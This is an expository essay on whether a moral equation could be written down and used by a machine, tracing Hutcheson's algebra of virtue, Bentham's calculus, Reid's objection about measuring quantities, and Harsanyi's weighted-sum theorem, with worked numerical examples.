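# Can a moral equation be written down and used by a machine to rank outcomes and judge actions?

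## What a moral equation would have to do

A moral equation is a function that takes in the morally relevant facts about a situation or an action and returns a single moral score. A person could use it to compare two possible futures by comparing their scores. A programmer could use it to build an automated moral judge, a machine that judges actions or ranks situations without a person deciding each case. Proposals go back at least to 1725, when the philosopher Francis Hutcheson set out an algebra of virtue. Jeremy Bentham described a calculus of pleasures and pains later that century, and economists and computer scientists have since added other formulas.

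AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that general-purpose AI systems will have to make fallible moral judgments if they are to behave well across the range of uses people intend for them. It says these judgments resemble beliefs in that they aim to be correct, and resemble desires in that they move whoever makes them to act. A moral equation addresses only the first of these, so designers would also need a way to get the machine to act on the score.

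### Ranking states and judging actions

The phrase "moral equation" covers two different tasks. The first is to rank world states. A world state is a description of how things are, or would be after an action, detailed enough to include whatever matters morally. The second is to judge whether an action is required, permitted or wrong.

Whether an outcome is bad and whether anyone acted wrongly are separate questions. An earthquake that destroys a city makes the world worse, yet nobody has acted wrongly. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone leaves the world much as it was, but most people would still call the drive wrong.

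Consequentialism is the view that an action is right or wrong only because of how good its outcome is. On this view, we can judge the available actions by ranking the outcomes they would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also gives a broader definition, on which rightness need only depend on consequences of some kind, and notes that this includes the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The narrower definition gives a moral equation its role because it makes rightness depend on the value of the consequences.

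Even for consequentialists, a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether an act is right, because different rules can be applied to the same ranking. Suppose someone can give $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to a charity, and larger gifts have better outcomes. Under a maximising rule, only the best available act is right, so both smaller gifts are wrong. Under a satisficing rule, an act is right if its outcome is good enough, so giving $1,000 might be permissible. Under a progressive rule, an act need only leave the world better than doing nothing would have, which all three gifts do. Scalar consequentialists don't divide acts into right and wrong, and say only that giving $1,000 is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000.

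A moral equation also has to settle how luck affects its judgments. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. If actions are judged by their actual outcomes, Alice acted wrongly. Some consequentialists accept this but add that she is blameless, while others judge by the outcomes that were likely or foreseeable when she acted. A machine that judges actions in advance has to use something like the second approach, since it can only work with probabilities.

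### Why many people reject the step

The standard objection is a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, has organs that would save all five. If the doctor kills him and operates, nobody will find out. The state with five survivors seems to rank above the state with one, so the maximising rule requires the doctor to kill him, and most people find that abominable.

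Deontology is the family of views on which the rightness of a choice depends on something other than its outcome, usually on whether it conforms to a moral norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the familiar form, in which some choices are wrong however good their effects, even when one such choice would prevent several others of exactly the same kind. Deontologists also defend permissions to do less good than one could. For example, someone may buy a $100 pair of shoes even though giving the money to a charity would do far more good.

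Consequentialists have tried to accommodate Transplant by changing the ranking. If they count a killing as worse than five deaths from illness, the doctor should not operate. But suppose the five are dying because other people tried to murder them. Operating then results in one killing instead of five, so it ranks higher again. A second repair lets the ranking depend on who is acting, so that from the doctor's standpoint a killing she commits is worse than killings by others. Critics then change the case so that the doctor herself wounded the five. If she lets them die, she will have killed five people, so operating ranks higher even from her own standpoint.

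Rule consequentialists instead judge the act by the rule that would permit it. If people generally accepted a rule allowing secret organ harvesting, doctors would misjudge cases and patients would stay away from hospitals, so the rule is bad and the act is wrong. Direct consequentialists find this convoluted and ask why other doctors' mistakes should make this doctor's act wrong when she knows that she is not mistaken.

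Philosophers still dispute whether every duty can be rewritten as a ranking of some sort. A moral equation therefore needs more input than a count of the living and the dead at the end. Depending on which theory is right, the input may also have to include who caused what, who is acting, what they intended and which rules people live under.

Someone may accept that acts can be judged by ranking their outcomes and still not want anybody to do the calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion of what makes acts right, not as a procedure for deciding what to do. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers don't compute forces before a shot. This distinction is a problem for automation because an automated judge needs a procedure. An equation could be correct as a criterion but useless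 in a machine because nobody can supply the inputs.

### When numbers can stand in for a ranking

Verdicts aside, a ranking should have two properties to serve a moral equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states them for a single person's preferences, and they carry over directly to "morally at least as good as".

- Completeness: for any two states A and B, either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A (both hold when they are equally good).
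- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Both conditions have critics. There may be no answer to whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and some philosophers hold that certain values are incomparable. Transitivity has firmer support. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A strictly above C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. They end up with A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. The philosopher John Broome goes further and treats transitivity as part of what "better" means.

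A utility function assigns numbers to states so that better states get higher numbers and equally good states get the same number. For a finite set of states, one exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Such a ranking has no gaps or loops, so we can list the states from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and number the places.

Cleveland notes in *Introduction to Decision Theory* that the result also holds when the set is countable, meaning its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, perhaps without end. A standard construction gives each state the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the nth state on the list ranks below it. A better state's sum then includes every term in a worse state's sum, plus the term for the worse state itself, so it is larger.

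The guarantee does not extend to uncountable sets. Suppose liberty and comfort both vary continuously, and the smallest gain in liberty outweighs any loss of comfort. A formula would have to give each level of liberty its own stretch of the number line to hold all its levels of comfort, and the line does not have room for that many separate stretches. A formula can still represent a strict priority if the prior item comes in whole units, such as the number of rights violations. One can compress welfare into the range between 0 and 1 and subtract the number of violations, so that no amount of welfare makes up for a violation.

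A digital computer compares finitely many descriptions, so the finite case of the theorem applies. But the theorem guarantees only that numbers can represent a ranking somebody already has. It gives no reason to expect that a short formula about harm, happiness or consent would generate those numbers.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function built this way is ordinal, meaning only the order of its numbers matters. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000. This is enough to pick the best of several certain outcomes, but not to choose when outcomes depend on chance. For example, suppose one gamble gives even odds of states scored 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of states scored 0 and 5. The average scores are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the four states in the same order, but the averages become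 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

To weigh risks, a moral equation has to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to do this with lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's score is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. We can choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the traveller's preferences fix everything else. Decision theorists call such a scale interval-valued, or cardinal.

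People's choices don't reveal how strongly one person feels compared with another. Two travellers could agree on every ranking and every lottery even if one finds the three cities anything from hell to a dream come true and the other finds them merely bad to quite bad. An interpersonal comparison, the claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss, therefore needs an assumption from outside the measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out. Any formula that adds up scores across people makes such an assumption.

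### Three parts of a formula

A small example brings out the working parts. In state A, two people have well-being 10 and 2. In state B they have 5 and 5. The plain sum prefers A, by 12 to 10. Someone who cares about equality might subtract a penalty for the gap between the two people:

score = (sum of well-being) − k × (gap)

The gap is 8 in A and 0 in B, so A scores 12 − 8k and B scores 10 whatever k is.

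| k | Score of A | Score of B | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | A |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 10 | A |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | B |

The order reverses once k exceeds 0.25. No fact about the two people settles what k should be, so whoever writes the formula has to make a moral judgment in choosing it. Rearranged, the formula gives the better-off person a weight of 1 − k and the worse-off person a weight of 1 + k. The two count equally at k = 0, and only the worse-off person counts at k = 1. Above 1, making the better-off person happier lowers the score even though nobody loses anything, which few people would accept.

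A moral equation first needs component concepts, the terms it takes as input. Here the only one is well-being, and the example supplies numbers for it, which real cases do not. In *The Morality Machine*, Badger imagines a computer that could answer any moral dilemma, and reports on a classroom game in which his students had to write its program as an ordered list of principles. Some wanted to add a rule against causing suffering, so that nobody could divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto one. Badger then changed the case so that the one worker would lose only a foot. He suspected that many who refused to kill would be willing to maim, which would mean narrowing the rule to "significant" suffering. The verdict would then depend on whether an injury such as losing a whole leg counts as significant, and the program has no definition of that word.

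The second part consists of weights and a rule of aggregation. A weight is a number that sets how much one component or person counts against another, and aggregation combines the separate scores into one. The plain sum depends on the interpersonal comparison already described, even though it looks neutral. If we measure the second person's well-being in units half as large, 2 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 10. That person's own ranking stays the same, but the plain sum now ranks B above A, by 15 to 14.

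The same difficulty arises between values. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) treats a value as a way of ranking states of affairs, and notes that different moral values give different rankings. In its example, a politician must decide whether to approve a chemical plant beside a pristine forest. Rejection ranks first for conservation, while approval ranks first for jobs. The politician settles on approval with a high-quality filter and a promise to replant. The two rankings alone cannot justify that compromise, because it depends on how much forest the filter saves, how many jobs it eliminates, and how many jobs a given amount of forest is worth.

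A moral equation can combine values without adding them. Badger's preferred program puts its principles in strict order, with respect for people's deepest commitments first, then reducing suffering, then promoting autonomy. He argues that if the first two were swapped, the machine would approve of overdosing a terminally ill patient without asking him. Other philosophers reject adding altogether. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A world with a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. If Moore is right, a ranking of whole worlds can still exist, but a formula that scores each component separately and adds the results will misrank some worlds.

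The third part is the rule that turns scores into verdicts. With k at 0.5, state B scores 10 and state A scores 8. The designer's choice among the rules from the charity example determines whether bringing about A is wrong or only less good, and a deontologist will want to know how A comes about before answering. A proposal can be sound in one part and empty in another, so it helps to ask what any formula's terms mean, where its weights come from, and how it turns a score into a verdict of "wrong".

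### Two meanings of "non-moral"

Before a machine can judge an action, it has to recognise which questions are moral ones. People blur this by using "non-moral" both for what is immoral and for what lies outside morality. Lee (2004), in *The Genus of Morality*, separates the two meanings. Calling the robbery of an elderly woman immoral assesses it morally, whereas calling it illegal, stupid or costly assesses it by another standard. Lee uses "non-moral" only for standards of this second kind, such as those of law, prudence and etiquette, and for the reasons and rules that belong to them.

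Lee is inclined to call tying one's shoes neither right nor wrong, and takes this to show that two categories are too few. He sorts actions into three categories, the prohibited, the merely permissible and the required, and adds a scale from bad to good within the merely permissible. Picking up a hitchhiker is permissible and good, choosing one shirt over another is neutral, and heroic sacrifice is very good. Only goodness comes in degrees in this scheme, so a single score needs cut-off points to reproduce the three categories. Lee grants that some thinkers would keep only the continuous scale.

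Lander University's *What is a Moral Issue?* offers a working test that counts an issue as moral if it has the potential to help or harm anyone, including oneself. The test would exclude most shoe-tying but include some cases, since a loose lace at the top of a staircase can injure the wearer. Which issues count as moral therefore depends on the facts and on how harm is defined.

A single number cannot capture all these distinctions. A score of zero might belong to an act with no moral significance, or to one whose large benefits and large harms cancel out. A machine that treats the two alike will either treat trivial acts as moral questions or approve high-stakes decisions without scrutiny.

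## Hutcheson's algebra and Bentham's calculus

Francis Hutcheson published his algebra in 1725, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, whose title page lists an "Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Hutcheson believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness. His algebra is a way to estimate how benevolent a person is. Observers can't see benevolence directly, so they have to infer it from how much good the person did and how much the person was able to do.

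### How the algebra works

Hutcheson's first axiom is that the public good a person produces is the product of that person's benevolence and ability. He calls the amount of good its "moment", which gives the letter M:

M = B × A, and therefore B = M / A

Suppose a rich merchant could do 100 units of good in a year and does 20, while a shopkeeper could do 10 and does 8. The merchant's benevolence is 20/100, or 0.2, and the shopkeeper's is 8/10, or 0.8. Hutcheson admitted that applying mathematics to morals might look extravagant and wild, but he valued this result because it meant that neither poverty nor disability shuts anyone out of heroic virtue. His own example was an honest shopkeeper who is a kind friend and a charitable neighbour.

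People often help others partly for their own sake, so Hutcheson adds self-love, S, as a second force. Self-love multiplied by ability gives the private good, or interest, that a person pursues: I = S × A.

- Self-love and benevolence push the same way. The good produced is M = (B + S) × A, so B = (M − I) / A.
- Self-love pushes against benevolence. The good produced is M = (B − S) × A, so B = (M + I) / A.

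Suppose the merchant gives partly because he expects 5 units' worth of extra trade, and the shopkeeper gives up 1 unit of comfort. The merchant's score falls to (20 − 5)/100, or 0.15, and the shopkeeper's rises to (8 + 1)/10, or 0.9. Only motives count here, so the merchant's score would stay at 0.2 if the extra trade came as a surprise, or if he would have given just as much without it.

Hutcheson also says that virtue is perfect, with a score of 1, when M equals A, because nobody can do more good than their ability allows. He uses this to explain the Stoics' boast that an innocent creature can equal the gods in virtue. This maximum conflicts with the correction for sacrifice, because if the shopkeeper does all 10 units of good in his power and gives up 1 unit to do it, he scores 11/10.

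The same axioms measure vice, with hatred in place of benevolence and evil in place of good. Suppose a killer has ability 100 and does 50 units of evil. His hatred score is 0.5. If he also expected an inheritance worth 20 units, the correction for interest lowers the score to 0.3. Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modernised text as *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), calls this absurd. The subtraction makes sense if the score measures only how much the killer hated his victim, since greed explains part of what he did, but not if it measures how bad the killing was. Bennett adds that Hutcheson undermines his own account by saying that what he calls hatred is more often self-love combined with carelessness.

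### Comparing people and comparing actions

To choose between actions, Hutcheson instead multiplies the happiness an action gives each person by the number of people who enjoy it. He concludes that the best action "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". An action that gives ten people 3 units each therefore beats one that gives two people 10 units each, by 30 to 20.

Hutcheson then qualifies this by allowing the "dignity, or moral importance" of the people affected to make up for their small number. This introduces a weight, but he gives no scale for it. An immense harm to a few people can also outweigh a small benefit to many. The agent must also consider how other people will probably respond, for example by copying the action where it does harm. In the second edition he added that the good a gift does depends on the recipient's poverty as well as the gift's size, so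 a gift from a rich person to a poor one can create more happiness than it takes away.

Hutcheson uses the word "virtue" for the results of both calculations. When self-interest plays no part, the two rank one person's options in the same order, because her ability is the same for every option and dividing by it doesn't change the order. They can disagree when we compare different people. The merchant does more good than the shopkeeper, 20 units against 8, but the shopkeeper's benevolence score is four times the merchant's. A machine that used B = M / A to decide which donation to encourage would be judging outcomes by a measure of character.

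Wolfgang Leidhold's notes to the 2008 edition of the *Inquiry* show that Hutcheson removed the equations from the fourth edition, in 1738, although one printing of that edition still has them. Hutcheson explained in the preface that they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". But the revised text still says in words that virtue varies directly with the good produced and inversely with ability.

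### Bentham's procedure

Jeremy Bentham set the agent's virtue aside and tried to value pleasures and pains themselves. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he lists seven circumstances that affect their value:

- intensity: how strong the pleasure or pain is
- duration: how long it lasts
- certainty: how likely it is to occur
- propinquity: how soon it will occur
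- fecundity: the chance that more of the same kind will follow, pleasure after pleasure or pain after pain
- purity: the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- extent: how many people it affects

The procedure starts with one of the people whom the action affects most directly.

1. Value each pleasure that the action produces for this person at first.
2. Value each pain that it produces at first.
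3. Value each later pleasure. This covers the fecundity of the first pleasures and the impurity of the first pains.
4. Value each later pain. This covers the fecundity of the first pains and the impurity of the first pleasures.
5. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the difference.
6. Repeat for everyone else affected, and add the results. If pleasure outweighs pain, the action has a good tendency overall.

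Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to practise the drums for an hour tonight. Three neighbours will be trying to sleep, and she has a concert on Saturday. Bentham's chapter has no formula for combining intensity, duration and certainty, so the example multiplies them. An asterisk marks each number that somebody has to invent.

| Who | Pleasure or pain | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
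| Ruth | enjoys playing tonight | 6* | 1 | 0.9 | +5.4 |
| Ruth | has sore wrists tonight | 1* | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ruth | plays better on Saturday | 4* | 2 | 0.5* | +4.0 |
| Ruth | has an awkward talk tomorrow | 2* | 0.5 | 0.4* | −0.4 |
| Each neighbour | hears the noise tonight | 3* | 1 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Each neighbour | is tired at work tomorrow | 2* | 4 | 0.25* | −2.0 |

Ruth gains 8.5 and three neighbours lose 4.4 each, or 13.2 in all, so the total is −4.7 and Ruth should not play. If the noise has an intensity of 1 instead of 3, each neighbour loses 2.8, the total becomes +0.1, and she should play.

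Ruth can count the neighbours, estimate the hours, and guess some of the probabilities from past evenings, but she has to invent the intensities because she can't look them up. The intensities must put her pleasure and her neighbours' pain on one scale, which requires an interpersonal comparison. She also has to invent a discount for delay and a cut-off for who counts as affected, neither of which appears in the table. The example sets the discount at zero, so Saturday's pleasure counts as much as tonight's. The cut-off matters because the neighbours' colleagues may also suffer tomorrow.

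Bentham asked people to keep this procedure in mind, but did not expect them to go through all of it before every moral judgment or every decision by a legislature or court. He thought their reasoning would become more exact the closer it came to the procedure. He also argued that people already value their own interests this way. His best example is an estate in land, which is valuable for the pleasures it brings and the pains it prevents. Its price depends on how long the owner will hold it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. Intensity is the hardest quantity to put a number on, and Bentham admits that buyers do not consider it, because it depends on what each owner does with the land.

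### Reid's objection

The main objection to this sort of arithmetic came four decades before Bentham's book. In November 1748 the Royal Society heard *An Essay on Quantity* by Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister who later became a leading philosopher. Reid wrote it after reading a treatise that applied "simple and compound ratios" to virtue and merit. He doesn't name the treatise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies it as Hutcheson's *Inquiry*. Hutcheson had removed his equations by then, but that didn't answer Reid's objection, which was to the ratios.

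Reid limits the word "quantity" to what people can measure. He thinks some writers had defined it too broadly, as anything that comes in degrees. Pain comes in degrees, but to talk about an amount of pain, people would need a standard pain that everyone recognised and a way to tell whether another pain exceeded it by a half, a fifth or a tenth. With these, a patient could report the quantity of his pain as easily as the time it began.

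Reid allowed that people can measure some things indirectly. We measure length directly, by other lengths, and know what two feet are if we know what one foot is. We can see that one body moves faster than another, but "twice as fast" has no meaning until we define speed by the distance covered in a given time. For indirect measurement, Reid required that a thing come in degrees and that each degree correspond to a definite amount of something we can already measure. He granted that pleasure, wisdom and the affections come in degrees, but nobody had shown that they meet the second condition, and he doubted that anyone ever would.

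Until someone measures the affections, Reid says, calculating virtue from them is only "to ring Changes upon Words". The ratios may help to illustrate what people already know, but they add no knowledge. His argument also applies to Bentham, because Reid says people cannot measure the intensity of a pain. It even applies to some of Bentham's probabilities. Reid thought people could measure chances in lotteries, where they can count equally likely cases, but not most other kinds of probability. The one-in-four chance that Ruth's neighbour will be tired tomorrow is one of these other kinds, since nobody counted cases to find it.

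### Whether an ordering is enough

One reply is that a choice needs only an ordering, which Reid concedes. A balance shows which of two stones is heavier even if nobody has defined a kilogram. An ordering is enough for some moral comparisons. If two people have equal ability and similar circumstances, the one who does more good shows more benevolence, and Hutcheson makes this a separate axiom. If Ruth could get the same practice at noon, while her neighbours are out, she wouldn't need numbers to see that noon is better.

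An ordering of the inputs is not enough to compare the merchant with the shopkeeper, because the merchant does more good but also has more ability. The four amounts of good in that example were 8, 10, 20 and 100. Replacing them with 1, 10, 90 and 100 keeps their order, but the shopkeeper's score becomes 1/10 and the merchant's becomes 90/100, so the merchant is now the more virtuous of the two.

Part of Reid's objection doesn't apply to Hutcheson's formula, because the formula doesn't need a unit. If A is the most good that a person could have done, as Hutcheson's account of perfect virtue suggests, then B is the share of it that the person did. Halving the unit turns 8 out of 10 into 16 out of 20, which is the same share. But someone still has to judge how one amount of good compares with another, and how much good the merchant could have done.

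Rough ratios can also be enough. With the other numbers in Ruth's table fixed, including 6 for the intensity of her enjoyment, the total is negative whenever the intensity of the noise is above about 1.04. She need only judge that an hour of noise is at least a fifth as bad for a neighbour as an hour of drumming is good for her. She might be confident of this without knowing whether the true figure is a third or a half. Reid was therefore too strict if he meant that calculation is useless without exact measurement, because large errors can leave the result unchanged unless the decision is close.

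Later work partly meets Reid's second condition. The lottery method of Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern matches the strength of a person's preference to a probability, and Reid accepts lottery chances as measurable. Health economists value treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which relate the value of health to time. The modern argument for adding people's utilities starts from lottery scales. As with the two travellers, though, lotteries can't show how Ruth's enjoyment compares with her neighbour's lost sleep.

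Reid devoted the second half of his essay to a dispute in physics over how to measure force. Newton's followers held that the force of a moving body is proportional to its velocity, while Leibniz's held that it is proportional to the square of its velocity. Both sides agreed that a faster body has more force. Reid argued that no experiment could show which side was right, because they defined "double the force" differently and either could translate the other's results into its own terms. The same change of scale would reverse the result in Ruth's table. If we square every intensity, the pleasures and pains stay in the same order of strength, but the total goes from −4.7 to +13.5, so by the calculation she should now play.

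## Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Bentham's procedure ends by adding up everyone's balance of pleasure and pain. He could instead have given extra weight to whoever was worst off, but he gave no reason for choosing a sum, and Mill said little more, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a defence in 1955 by proving that any moral ranking that meets a few conditions on choice under risk must order outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. His is the strongest argument that a moral equation must have one particular form.

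### The premises

The theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result. The group of people stays the same throughout, so the theorem doesn't settle whether adding people improves the world. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, relies on three premises:

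- Individual rationality: each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Moral rationality: the moral ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between lotteries p and q, then p and q are morally equally good. In symbols, if p ~ᵢ q for every person i, then p ~ q.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Independence means that if P is at least as good as Q, then a 30% chance of P with R otherwise is at least as good as a 30% chance of Q with R otherwise, and the same holds for any other probability.

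Anyone whose ranking satisfies these axioms has a utility function u, and ranks lotteries by expected utility: the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. The moral ranking has a utility function of its own, W. The theorem's conclusion is that, for some numbers a₁ to aₙ and some constant c,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ + c

Harsanyi took each person's ranking to be that person's preferences. He allowed readers who distrust actual preferences to use the ones people would have if they had perfect information and reasoned carefully. Greaves reads each ranking as an ordering of what is better for that person, and the proof works either way.

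### Why a sum follows

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the result for two people dividing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so their utility scales each run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. Let W be 0 when both get coconuts.

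1. Toss a coin. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. Now change the prizes. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.
3. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut under both arrangements, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither minds which arrangement is used, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good.
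4. W for a lottery is the average of W over its outcomes. It follows that W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).
5. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 0.6 chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, he is indifferent too, so W(apple, coconut) = 0.6 × W(banana, coconut). The same reasoning for Bob gives W(coconut, strawberry) = 0.5 × W(coconut, banana).

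The score of giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is 0.6a₁ + 0.5a₂, where a₁ is W(banana, coconut) and a₂ is W(coconut, banana).

The general proof has the same structure. If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, the lotteries must be equally good, so W depends only on the list of expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages both their lists and their W scores. A function that always preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

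The three premises don't require the weights to be positive. A malicious ranking with W = −u₁ − u₂ satisfies all three, as does a ranking that ignores Bob. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger Pareto principle, which adds that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is morally better. A gain for Bob alone must then raise W, so his weight must be positive.

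### What the premises rule out

The theorem conflicts with the inequality penalty from the opening example, where the score was the sum of well-being minus k times the gap. For example, a coin flip might give two people lottery utilities of (10, 2) or (2, 10), while a safe policy gives each of them 5.9. Each person's expected utility from the coin flip is 6, so both prefer it. But with k at 0.5, the formula gives the coin flip a score of 8 and the safe policy a score of 11.8, so a machine using it would choose the safe policy even though everyone affected prefers the coin flip.

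*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue against adding a separate term for equality to an AI's utility function. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposed goal for an advanced AI.) A weighted sum can still favour equal incomes, because an extra $100 usually raises a poor person's utility more than a rich person's, but it can't favour equality in the utilities themselves.

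Some egalitarians accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries. However the coin lands, one person will end up with 2 and will wish the group had chosen the safe policy. Both people prefer the coin only because neither knows who will lose. Anyone who cares about the gap itself can reasonably count the certainty that someone will lose against the coin. The theorem gives them no independent reason to change their mind, since it assumes the Pareto principle for lotteries.

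Agreement can also rest on mistaken beliefs. Two people might both favour a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. Greaves reports Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's objection that people have authority over their tastes but not over the facts. Harsanyi's lotteries avoid this problem because everyone uses the same probabilities. A machine that asked real people about risky policies would have to separate what they want from what they expect to happen.

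### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility, so changing a unit can still reverse the plain sum's ranking, as it did in the opening section. Suppose two people have utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in state X, and 0.2 and 0.5 in state Y. X has the higher sum, 0.8 to 0.7. If we double the second person's utilities, Y has the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.0.

X ranks higher whenever 0.4a₁ exceeds 0.3a₂, that is, whenever the second person's weight is less than 4/3 of the first person's. Every positive pair of weights satisfies the premises, so the theorem is compatible with either ranking. But it reduces the designer's choice from any function of the two utilities to the ratio of the two weights, and the designer must use the same ratio for every comparison between these two people.

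A convention could fix the ratio. For example, a programmer could score each person's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, then add the scores. But this convention is itself an interpersonal comparison, and it would give equal weight to the two travellers from the opening section however strongly each feels about the cities.

### Why rankings alone are not enough

A designer who uses only each person's ranking avoids comparing strengths of feeling, but cannot choose between X and Y, because one person prefers each. Larger groups can vote, but the majority ranking may not be transitive. Suppose three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

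Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and returns a complete, transitive ranking.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
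- No single person's strict preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

The condition about pairs excludes the obvious ways to infer strength of preference. Suppose each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three people rank the options A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two move C to the bottom, making their ranking B-A-C, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The points method uses C's position to estimate how much someone prefers B to A, but the estimate is poor because people can put C between two options they barely distinguish.

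Replacing the rankings with lottery utilities isn't enough to remove the impossibility, because the rule must also be able to compare utilities across people. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds without such comparisons, even if the rule can use the strength of each person's preferences.

### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that people compare the utilities of different people all the time. For example, someone who can't use a concert ticket may give it to whichever friend would enjoy the concert most.

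He distinguishes comparing utility levels, which shows who is better off, from comparing utility differences, which shows who gains more. A sum requires only the differences. If X is chosen over Y, the first person gains 0.4 and the second loses 0.3, and the ranking depends only on which change is larger. Adding 10 to the second person's utility in every outcome would not change the ranking. John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is, requires the levels and not the differences.

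Harsanyi's account of how comparisons work uses an extended utility function, V:

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ describes the resources that person i has in situation A. Rᵢ lists the psychological traits, formed by genes, upbringing and experience, that explain why i's tastes differ from other people's. Because Rᵢ accounts for all these differences, V is the same function for everyone. We judge the ticket's value to a friend by putting the concert and the friend's traits into our best estimate of V.

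Nobody knows the true V, and Harsanyi expected significant errors in estimating it, especially for people from very different cultures. He replied that a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He also argued in 1955 that if two people are alike in every way we can observe, it would be gratuitous to suppose that one of them gets more satisfaction from the same income. But he admitted that if admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art claim great enjoyment, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

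This makes a reasonable case that comparisons can be true or false, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them. As the two travellers show, a machine couldn't learn V from choices alone. It would also need an assumption about which people are alike in the relevant ways, and its programmers would have to defend that assumption.

### The impartial observer

Even on a common scale, the weights could be unequal. An official might give fellow citizens twice as much weight as foreigners. Harsanyi argues for equal weights by asking which society someone would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. They must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their job and income, so a vegetarian imagining life as a butcher shouldn't be disgusted by the meat.

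With n people, the chance of being each one is 1/n. The observer's expected utility is therefore

(u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ) / n

Everyone's weight is 1/n, and if the original numbers for X and Y are on a common scale, X ranks above Y, by 0.4 to 0.35. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that this average follows from rational impersonal preferences "without any additional ethical postulates". But the equal chances are an ethical assumption, because they determine how much each person counts. Someone who thought that children should count double could make the observer twice as likely to be any given child as any given adult, and the same mathematics would give children double weight. The observer also needs V to compare the lives, so two observers with different estimates can reach different totals.

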